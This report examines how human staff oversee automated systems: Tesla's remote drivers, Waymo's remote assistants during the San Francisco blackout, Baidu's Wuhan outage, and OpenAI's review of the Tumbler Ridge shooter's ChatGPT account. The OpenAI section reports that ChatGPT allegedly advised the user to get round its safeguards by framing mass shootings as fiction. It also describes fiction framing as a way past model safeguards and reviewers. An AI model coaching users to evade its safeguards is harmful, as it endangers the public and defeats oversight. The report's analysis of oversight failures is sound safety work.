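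Delay is unlikely to have been the main cause of the Houston crash, because at 2 mph the car travels only 27 centimetres during a 300-millisecond delay. The worker hit the stump because they did not know it was there, and a perfect connection would not have revealed it. Delay is a more plausible factor in the January crash, where one corner of the car scraped a barricade. At 9 mph, a car pointing five degrees off its intended line drifts about 10 centimetres sideways in 300 milliseconds, enough to turn a narrow miss into a scrape. But the driver could also have scraped the barricade by misjudging the car's width on a screen, and Tesla has not published the video or the length of the delay.

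### Taking over a car that is already stuck

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Someone who has driven down a street already has much of this when something goes wrong. They know that the road narrowed, there was a kerb on the left and a van was following.

Tesla explained in its letter that its remote drivers watch a queue of help requests, connect to a car only when software assigns it to them, and take direct control only after all other options have failed. So a remote driver who takes control has probably not seen the car arrive at the place where it got stuck. They also cannot feel a slope or a tyre hitting a kerb. In the fence crash, a driver in the car would have felt the kerb and might have stopped there.

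This differs from the inattention that contributed to the death in Tempe, where Uber's safety driver had watched an uneventful road for too long. A remote driver sees the road only after a request arrives, and then has to understand an unusual scene without having seen what led up to it. Rest breaks and cameras that detect drowsiness help against fatigue, but they don't provide that context. Tesla says it has software to detect distraction and limits its remote staff to about seven and a half hours of active work per shift.

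Requiring the car to be stationary before a remote driver takes over, as Tesla does, is a better safeguard against this problem. The driver can then look around for as long as necessary before moving, but this helps only if drivers use that time. Tesla audits selected sessions every week to assess what it calls remote recovery metrics. If those metrics include speed of recovery, the audits could encourage drivers to set off before they understand the scene.

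The British research organisation TRL studied a related problem, how to move safety drivers out of test vehicles. British rules allowed such trials if a remote operator could oversee the vehicle as effectively as someone inside it. In *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) found it unclear how a company would demonstrate this. They also noted that safety arguments for trials with a driver on board had concentrated on operational safety. Once the driver leaves the vehicle, the argument must also cover the technical system that connects the two.

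Tesla could test part of this equivalence. Its staff already practise on simulated versions of real cases and must pass an assessment before they support live cars. In the simulator, half of them could watch the last 30 seconds before the car stopped, and the other half could connect without that footage, as they do in service. If the second group hit more kerbs and posts, Tesla would know that a short replay on connection was worth the extra time. The test scenes would need to include obstacles outside the camera's view, because a driver who does well with visible obstacles can still hit a tree stump that the camera doesn't show.

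### Whether 10 mph is slow enough

Tesla's main protection is its speed limit for remote driving. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 10 mph has a ninth of the energy it has at 30 mph. The limit also gives a remote driver more time to notice a mistake. Tesla argues that remote driving lets it promptly move a car from a bad position without waiting for emergency services or its own field staff. That is a benefit if the car has stopped in a lane of fast traffic.

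The cars in Austin hit the fence at 8 mph and the barricade at 9 mph, both below the limit. If the limit already applied in July 2025, it worked as intended both times and the cars still crashed. A safety argument can say that the limit makes crashes less severe, but should not use it as evidence that remote drivers rarely crash.

A slow crash can still injure someone, as the monitor's injury shows. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes another Tesla crash in Austin, at 5 mph, that led to hospital treatment for a minor injury. That crash is not known to have involved a remote driver. In the fence crash, the car's path is more worrying than its speed, because it climbed a kerb, and people walk and stand behind kerbs expecting cars to stay on the other side. At 8 mph a car can knock down a child or an elderly person and then drive over them.

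An independent check by the car would help more than a lower speed limit alone. In Austin in January 2026, Waymo's car had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about a bus's signals. A fence is a much easier case because it stands in the car's path, and the car can brake for it whatever the remote driver commands. The conditions Tesla gave the senator for accepting direct control do not include an obstacle check. The car may still have such a check, but it may have failed to detect these objects, or the remote driver may be able to override it. In either case, the crashes show that the car cannot be relied on to refuse a command to drive into a fixed object.

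Waymo's untried recovery tool is stricter, limiting the car to 2 mph and fixed steering angles. A car at 2 mph has one twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 10 mph, and would usually stop within a metre or two even if the command came late. But fixed angles would not get a car out of a narrow dead end, and a car crossing a busy road at that speed is exposed to traffic for longer.

Whether the hazard is acceptable therefore depends on how dangerous it would be to leave the car where it is. On a dead-end street in Houston, the car could have waited for an employee to come and drive it out. On a fast road, another vehicle hitting the stationary car may well be a greater risk than a remote driver scraping a barrier. A safety argument could allow remote driving only where it is less dangerous than leaving the car in place, and require the car to brake for anything it detects. Tesla describes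 remote driving as a last resort after other remote measures. This is a different test, because those measures can all fail on a street where the car could safely wait.

Tesla may come to depend more on its remote drivers with its newest vehicle, the Cybercab. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with Cybercabs that have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. A passenger cannot take over, and an employee who reaches a stranded Cybercab can drive it away only if it has controls they can attach.

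### Five crashes and an unknown number of sessions

Companies file reports only about crashes. Every remote takeover in the crash data therefore ended in a collision, as Loynds and Lambert both point out, and the same would be true if Tesla's remote drivers succeeded 99.99% of the time.

To calculate a crash rate, outsiders would need the number of sessions in which staff drove a car remotely. Five crashes in 1,000 sessions would be one in 200, a poor record for moving a car slowly over a short distance, while five in 100,000 would be one in 20,000. Tesla describes remote driving as rare, which suggests fewer sessions and so a higher rate, but either number could count as rare for a fleet that has driven millions of miles.

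Remote drivers almost certainly crashed more often per mile than the ADS did, and probably many times more often, though the comparison is rough. Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes up to the end of September 2026, so remote drivers were involved in about 12% of them. They are a last resort and limited to 10 mph, so they can hardly have driven 12% of the miles. But they take over where the software has failed, often close to kerbs, posts and barriers, so we can't tell from this comparison whether they are bad at a routine task or reasonably good at a hard one.

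Tesla could settle much of this from its own records, since it logs every remote action. The useful figures would be the number of sessions, distance driven, measured delay in each session and number of times a car touched or nearly touched something. Five crashes would still allow only a loose estimate of the crash rate. If they had occurred over 10,000 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 12 per 10,000. Near misses are more common than crashes, so counting them would show much sooner whether a change to the video, training or speed limit had made remote driving safer.

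## Too many requests at once: San Francisco, December 2025

Waymo's remote assistants usually answer a car within seconds, because only a few cars need help at a time. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. By evening, the hundreds of Waymo cars on the streets were sending requests faster than the assistants could answer them.

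### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Waymo (2026) wrote in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars spent time in the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo designs its ADS to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The ADS sometimes also asks a remote assistant to confirm that the car can safely cross, and the car waits for the answer.

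SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) contains the city's own evidence, which the transport agency filed on behalf of the emergency management, fire and police departments. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained text messages that Mayor Daniel Lurie exchanged with Waymo's co-chief executive that evening, and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reprints the Chronicle's story.

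| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals. | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. | Waymo |
| About 3 p.m. | City dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. | SFMTA |
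| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level, and answers slow down. | Waymo |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo that a car is blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue. | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the recall. | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about robotaxis than at any other time that day. | SFMTA |
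| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo tells the mayor that every location on the mayor's list is clear. | Mass Transit |

A shortage of assistants can't explain all of this. The car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before requests surged, and dispatchers were already phoning Waymo two hours before the surge.

The suspension stopped new rides but did not clear the streets quickly. Cars already out still had to park or drive back to a depot, and many would have met more dark traffic lights on the way. Philip Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He saw no sign of a fault in the driving software and called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once.

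At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo gave San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, two reasons for the delay. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, and that Waymo wanted to get riders to their destinations instead of cancelling their trips. The second reason is weak, because a company can refuse new bookings while it finishes the rides in progress.

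### What the 1,593 stops include

California's regulator counts a "stoppage event" when a robotaxi stands still for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo recorded 1,593 of them in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., a number it at first treated as confidential. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest.

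Waymo warned the commission against using the total to measure its effect on traffic. Some of the cars were nowhere near a dark signal and had stopped for a congested merge, another driver's erratic behaviour or a stationary vehicle ahead. Waymo also said that only an expert reviewing each stop could tell whether the car had needed help. Both caveats are reasonable and mean that the total may overstate the problem. But the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, pointed out that the two-minute threshold leaves out shorter stops, which can also back up traffic at a busy junction.

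The total counts long stops rather than cars. Only 829 robotaxis were in the area, averaging almost two long stops each, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis.

The 96% figure does not measure delay, because a car that drives on by itself after three minutes counts the same as one that does so after 40. Waymo has not published the number of requests, the response times or the length of the stops. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), a separate city agency, recorded that Waymo's representatives declined to tell the supervisors how long the company's cars had obstructed traffic.

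Waymo told KQED that its own roadside crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars, and that emergency crews had moved two more. The city found at least four incidents in which emergency crews had moved a robotaxi, and thinks the true number was higher because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records.

The driving software handled most dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 long stops happened at dark signals, the cars made more than four crossings for each stop. With hundreds of cars on the road, the stops still caused trouble across the city. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport,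 and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

### How a backlog forms

Waymo has not said how many assistants were on duty that evening. Its figure of about 70 for February 2026 covers its fleet worldwide and includes the specialists who deal with crashes and the police.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a pool can fall behind. Suppose all 70 assistants are free to help San Francisco and each takes 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 140 requests a minute. If 100 requests arrive each minute, there is hardly any queue. If 200 arrive, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After five minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits just over two minutes (300 ÷ 140) before an assistant opens it.

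The backlog's growth slows as more cars stop, because a waiting car doesn't reach new dark signals and so sends no new requests. Suppose there are 800 cars and each drives for four minutes between requests, which produces the 200 requests a minute at the start. The backlog levels off when 560 cars are moving, because they send 560 ÷ 4 = 140 requests a minute, the most the assistants can handle. The other 240 cars are waiting, each for about 1.7 minutes per request.

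With these figures, the average stop stays below the regulator's two-minute threshold. It becomes much longer if the assistants also slow down, as they might when looking at a jammed junction in the dark. If each request takes a minute, twice as long as before, the pool clears only 70 a minute. Then 280 cars are moving and 520 are waiting for about 7.4 minutes each, more than four times as long as before.

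The order in which assistants answer requests also affects how long cars wait. Shortly after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could create spiralling delays, beyond what a lack of staff would cause. He noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant answers the second car in a line before the first, the second car still can't move and may have to request help again once the road ahead is clear. In the example with 30-second answers, wasting a third of the answers this way would cut useful capacity to about 93 a minute and lengthen the average stop from 1.7 to 4.6 minutes. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a form of triage for operational problems.

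A small pool of staff can serve thousands of cars only because the cars usually need help at different times. In a blackout, many need help at once, which makes it a common-cause failure even though nothing in the cars has broken. A record of answering within seconds on ordinary days is no evidence of how quickly staff can answer during a blackout. A safety argument would need a separate claim about the largest surge the staff can handle, supported by a test in which engineers send simulated requests at that rate.

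Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the supervisors that the company analyses demand and can add assistants to match. KQED reported that his colleague Sam Cooper, who manages incident response, could not say how many extra people Waymo had hired for surges. If Waymo could already add assistants this way in December, it did not add them fast enough.

### Whether the cars depend on their assistants

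Waymo has said that its assistants' answers are advice its cars can usually do without. Yet it told the commission that a car that requests help with a dark traffic signal waits until an assistant has handled the request.

The statements are compatible if they concern different things. The ADS does not need an assistant to avoid collisions, but some of the cars did need one to leave a junction. The harms in the city's records are blocked roads and delays, not collisions. A safety argument that considered only crashes would leave out the cars' dependence on assistants, even though a stopped car can prevent an ambulance from reaching a patient.

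Smith thinks this dependence could affect whether such a car counts as Level 4 under J3016. Earlier in 2025, Smith wrote that a car is Level 4 if it keeps moving safely, or reaches a minimal risk condition, while it waits for an assistant. A car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3. For four years Smith has urged SAE to set a minimum standard for minimal risk conditions, because otherwise a company might apply the term to almost any stop.

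Smith's distinction shows that claims about what a car does if nobody answers its request need evidence, though changing the label would not itself get a stopped car out of a junction. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody answers. Waymo could set a time limit after which a car either crosses without an answer, treating the junction as a four-way stop, or turns at the junction and parks.

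Waiting can be justified because a wrong move at a junction without working traffic lights can kill someone, whereas a stop usually delays other people by a few minutes. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was young. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to act without confirmation.

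Whether Riggs is right depends on how often an assistant's answer prevents a dangerous crossing, and Waymo has not published that figure. If assistants nearly always reply that the car can go, the check mostly adds delay. But if one reply in 200 prevents an unsafe crossing, dropping the check for 2,000 requests would allow ten such crossings.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo has largely accepted Riggs's view for blackouts. It can now mark a region as having lost power. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Jain as saying that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. This reduces the number of requests and should work better than hiring more assistants, provided the cars can judge these junctions alone. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can, though Waymo has not said how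 many followed an assistant's confirmation.

The change also helps only with dark signals. After an earthquake, cars might need help with rubble, crowds, burst water mains and closed roads too. The change also depends on a message reaching the cars. Smith pointed out that the cars could not have received any assistance if the mobile networks had failed along with the power. Smith did not know whether Waymo had a backup link.

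Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the invented example, answers start arriving late within five minutes, so the alert would help only if someone with authority to suspend service were ready to act on it. On 20 December, Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after the surge began.

### Dispatchers on hold

A fire crew that finds a stopped Waymo car in its way can call a dedicated hotline and ask the company to move it. Between about 3 and 8 p.m. on the day of the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls to this hotline, which lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. If the total includes that call, the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

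Two of the cases in SFMTA's filing show how the waiting affected emergency crews. In one, a stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA did not report what happened to the patient. In the other case, firefighters went to a burning building off Grant Avenue at 5:32. The first unit got there in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked a later one. A dispatcher who called Waymo about it at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. This was the car the mayor reported by text.

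Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars on 20 December had also delayed answers on the hotline. The same surge thus slowed both the assistants and the hotline, which someone making a safety argument might have counted as two safeguards, with the hotline available if the assistants failed to free a car.

Waymo also had six months to act on an earlier warning. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency operations centre, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. The episode undermined any claim that emergency crews can reach Waymo when the city is under strain.

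Cooper told the hearing that Waymo took full responsibility for the "communication gaps". KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Cooper also said the company now keeps a line open for large events. Since July 2026, California has required companies to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. The city also wants its "avoid the area" notices to go straight into Waymo's software, so that cars keep away from a fire without anyone having to phone. Cooper would not commit to that at the hearing.

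### The Austin shooting, March 2026

A stopped car can delay emergency crews even when the company's staff have no backlog. At about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, the day before the San Francisco hearing, a gunman opened fire on West Sixth Street in Austin. Four people died, including the gunman. City officials later described two separate blockages by Waymo cars, and most news coverage was about only the first.

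In April, Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, told two city committees that a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after the first emergency call. It blocked an ambulance, which took another route. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video, which Waymo and the police confirmed. The car had been attempting a U-turn and was sideways across the road. A police officer scanned a code on its side to contact Waymo, got in about 30 seconds later, and took nearly another minute to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

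In the other blockage, firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances. They said four to five Waymos were stacked at Sixth and Guadalupe streets with ambulances backing up behind them, The Austin Chronicle reported. Fire and police staff tried to wave the cars on for several minutes while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after someone contacted remote assistance.

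Officials said the blockage on Nueces Street had not affected patient care. Their statement does not cover the ambulances held up at Guadalupe Street, and the Chronicle reported no estimate of how long those ambulances waited.

In this case the assistants solved the problem once someone had reached them. The cars had difficulty with people directing traffic by hand, which a police lieutenant said the city had noticed since July 2023. Austin also expects companies to draw a virtual boundary around a major emergency to keep their cars about 1,000 feet from it. Patterson said Waymo's boundary that night was much smaller, so more of its cars could enter the area and need help.

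### The Dallas gas explosion, May 2026

On 28 May 2026 a gas explosion and fire at an apartment building in the Oak Cliff district of Dallas killed three people. An empty Waymo car stood sideways in a nearby street as fire engines arrived. KERA News verified body-camera video from Jonathan Banda, a deputy constable who tried to move the car (*Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo*, 2026).

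Banda told the car to go forward and reached in to grab the steering wheel before the car connected to a remote assistant. The assistant asked Banda to wait, and more than 30 seconds later said the system seemed to have a problem. When Banda offered to drive the car away, the assistant first asked for an agency and badge number. The encounter lasted about three and a half minutes.

Waymo disputes that the car blocked the street. It said the car was making a three-point turn and had given way to passing traffic, and that other vehicles got by unimpeded while Banda dealt with the car. In a local television interview included in FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, Banda said another engine was coming down the street with hoses the firefighters needed. Both accounts may be true, since a gap wide enough for a car may be too narrow for a fire engine.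 Neither KERA News nor FOX 35 Orlando identified an engine that the car had delayed.

Asking for a badge number helps prevent theft, because thieves would take some cars if Waymo unlocked them for anyone claiming to be a police officer. But asking took time while fire engines needed the street. Waymo could let the officer drive first and check their identity afterwards, since the car has cameras and the company can track it.

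The Dallas incident also shows why the time to reach a person is an incomplete measure. An assistant answered, and most of the delay after that came from a failed attempt to move the car remotely and from the identity check. A company could meet a 30-second limit on every call and still take several minutes to clear a road. A safety argument should use the time from an officer's first attempt to make contact until the car is out of the way.

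### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the technology company Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that police began receiving calls from the public at 8:57 p.m. The fault was in the robotaxi company's own system, whereas in San Francisco the power company's equipment failed and Waymo's staff could not keep up.

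The best estimate is that about 100 cars stopped. Reuters (2026) cited a traffic officer who put the number at at least 100, while a July 2026 commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng put it at 80 to 100. Police reported no injuries. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reported several rear-end collisions with the stationary cars, some of which had stopped in fast lanes or on elevated roads.

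Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", without specifying what failed. Passengers got a slightly more specific reason from Baidu's staff and equipment. One passenger told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that a recorded message in the car cited a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a broken link between the cars and the company's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. The ifeng commentary states as fact that the lost link triggered a programmed stop, but cites no source. Zhu's explanation is the most plausible available, but a faulty command from the servers could also have stopped many cars at once. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its remedies by early September, according to FintecDaily (2026), a Chinese financial news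 site.

Passengers had as much trouble reaching Apollo Go as San Francisco's dispatchers had reaching Waymo. TechNode reported failed emergency buttons, busy phone lines and a longest wait of nearly two hours. But the button worked for a passenger quoted by FintecDaily, who got through within seconds, was told that the network had failed, and walked away from the car. The passenger who spoke to Wang was on an elevated ring road and could have opened the door, but stayed inside because of passing traffic.

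Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. China also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026) but later resumed issuing them in some cities (AutoTechInsight, *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*). ifeng's technology desk reported on 3 August that passengers could again book cars in three of Wuhan's districts.

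More remote assistants would have shortened the stops in San Francisco, but they would have made no difference in Wuhan if the cars there had lost their connection. A car that can get out of traffic without help would reduce the harm in both cities. China has drafted a mandatory national standard that requires this. According to the ifeng commentary, an ADS must use its onboard systems to carry out a reasonable manoeuvre when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

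Engineers can test for this ability by cutting a car's link on a closed track and recording where it stops. The test would have to include a road like Wuhan's elevated ring road, because where there is no shoulder, the car has to keep driving on its own sensors until it reaches an exit.

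## Staff who review warnings: OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed them, closed the account and decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. Waymo's remote assistants could not keep up with requests during the San Francisco blackout, but OpenAI's reviewers did get to this case, so the main issue is how they decided what to do about it.

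### What OpenAI saw and decided

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the June decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence 16 days after the attack. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI found a violation and banned the account, but did not refer it because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referral.

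The user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated whether to notify the police, according to *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, Particle.news' summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Survivors and victims' families have since sued OpenAI. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports their claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. British Columbia's government alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

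No court has ruled on these allegations. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI confirmed it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities. But O'Leary did not say who made the final decision or whether any reviewer disagreed with it.

After the ban, the user got back on ChatGPT with a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned people who open new accounts, but the company discovered hers only after her name became public. It then reported the account to the police.

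In a court filing, OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site. OpenAI also says that she disliked ChatGPT's updates in the autumn of 2025, wrote that she would switch to another AI tool, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. OpenAI had closed her first account in June, so these later conversations presumably took place on her second. If so, ChatGPT was giving cautious answers to someone OpenAI had already banned over violence, while the company did not know who she was.

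### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company now handles such cases. The table lists failures that could happen at each step, only some of which apply to Tumbler Ridge.

| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Classifiers, reasoning models and other software scan users' messages and behaviour. | The software takes a real plan for fiction, or engineers have set it to flag too little. |
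| First review | A trained employee reads the flagged exchange in context, then dismisses it, bans the user or escalates the case. | The reviewer is hurried, misreads the tone or sees too little of the user's history. |
| Investigation | In the most serious cases, staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. | The criteria call for details that people planning violence seldom type. |
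| Referral | OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. | OpenAI cannot identify or locate the user, or the report reaches the wrong police force. |
| Police response | Officers decide whether to visit, investigate or do nothing. | They lack grounds to act, or they act against someone harmless. |

A user can disguise a real plan as fiction, which could get past a model's safeguards and also deceive a human reviewer. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge user to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If so, the model's behaviour was also part of the problem, and better reviewers would not have fixed that part.

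Banning a user also deprives the reviewers of information. The user can open another account, move to a competitor's chatbot or stop using chatbots, and OpenAI's staff can then no longer see whether the danger is growing, unless they recognise the new account. If the staff made no referral either, quite possibly nobody is monitoring the person. Letting a dangerous person keep using ChatGPT so that staff can watch would be hard to defend. But a ban protects mainly against the chatbot helping with an attack, and a safety argument should not count it as protection against the attack itself.

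### A base-rate example

Reviewers have a hard job even with good software, because harmless conversations far outnumber those in which someone is planning violence. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million conversations involve a real plan, and that the software flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers then receive about 10,090 flags, of which only 90, or fewer than 1%, are real.

If each flag takes ten minutes to read, the whole batch takes about 1,680 hours, or a week's work for 42 people. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) described the company's reviewers as "a small team" but did not give the number of staff or flags. The company's April description also omits the number of flags, as well as the error rates of its software and reviewers. Outsiders therefore cannot replace the invented figures with real ones.

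Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise 70% of the real plans and wrongly escalate 1% of the false alarms, they will pass on 63 users with real plans and about 100 harmless users. If OpenAI referred all of them to the police, about 61% of the people reported would have planned nothing. A stricter threshold would spare many of the harmless users but would also miss some of the 63 real cases.

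### Rare cases and repeated alerts

In this example, the reviewers miss 30% of real plans, which matches the result of an experiment on breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of them had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the session.

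The images were the same, so the difference came from the setting. According to the researchers, people who rarely see a target become more willing to decide that it is absent. A reviewer who has dismissed 100 violent short stories in a row may be quicker to dismiss the next flag. The exact figures may not apply to chat reviewers, who read text instead of searching an image and can ask a colleague for a second opinion.

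In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) analysed records of how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. The researchers found no evidence that workload itself had an effect. The study was observational, so part of the decline may reflect patients with many conditions, for whom ignoring some reminders was sensible.

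These findings matter when a company makes its software more sensitive, as OpenAI might after Tumbler Ridge. O'Leary promised to periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use. In the invented example, suppose engineers adjust the software to flag 95% of real plans instead of 90%, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Reviewers now get 95 real cases among about 50,000 flags. If the extra false alarms raise their miss rate from 30% to just 34%, they recognise slightly fewer real plans. Testing the software alone would show an improvement, so the company needs to test the software and reviewers together.

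It could do so by planting realistic cases among the flags and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers miss 30% of dangerous cases, an estimate based on 200 planted cases would usually be within about six percentage points of that rate. But adding all 200 to one batch of 10,090 flags would triple the share of dangerous cases and probably make the reviewers more alert than usual. Spreading them over ten batches would keep the share close to 1%, much as the mammogram researchers kept cancer rare.

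If the Journal's report is right, OpenAI's staff noticed the account and argued about it, so fatigue and rarity do not seem to explain the decision in June 2025. More attentive reviewers would have made little difference unless OpenAI had also had a different rule for telling the police, or its leaders had applied the rule differently.

### The threshold for telling the police

In an August 2025 post, OpenAI said that it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The April 2026 description is firmer and says that OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. It also allows for referral when a user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack.

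The main weakness of the old threshold was probably that it required a threat to be imminent. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so reviewers in June 2025 could have been right that no attack was imminent, even though one was still possible later. Imminence is a natural test when police must decide whether to send a car to an emergency call, but it suits conversation logs less well, because reviewers may see someone becoming more dangerous over months. OpenAI has kept the word "imminent", so the effect of its change depends on how strictly staff interpret that word.

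O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI made this judgement after the attack, so it is weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a similar account whose owner had not yet hurt anyone. In a better test, OpenAI would remove identifying details from the June conversations, mix them with conversations from other banned users, and give them all to trained reviewers who did not know which user had become violent. If most reviewers referred the June account, that would support OpenAI's claim. OpenAI would also learn how many of the other users they referred, and so how many people the police would hear about under the new criteria.

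OpenAI had started working with outside experts on its criteria several months before O'Leary's letter. If it had already loosened the criteria by February, it could have applied the looser version to accounts it had banned earlier. O'Leary did not mention such a review. It would take much less work than screening every conversation again, because accounts banned for violence are a small group that people have already looked at once.

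OpenAI also promised Canada that it would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and point people in distress to local help. Direct contacts with police save time once OpenAI has decided to refer someone to them, but they would have changed nothing in June 2025, when the company decided against a referral. Detecting the second account might have mattered more, because it would have given reviewers a second chance to assess the user, with new conversations to compare against the old ones.

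### The case for a referral and the case for restraint

Critics argue that OpenAI had the warning and did not pass it on. On this view, the company had already done the difficult part, finding one worrying account among hundreds of millions of users, and calling the police would have taken little effort. The police could also have combined the conversations with information OpenAI lacked, such as whether the user had access to guns. If two reviewers did recommend contacting the authorities, the company also overruled the people who knew the conversations best, as it had overruled expert testers who doubted the GPT-4o update.

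Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police to the banned account. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

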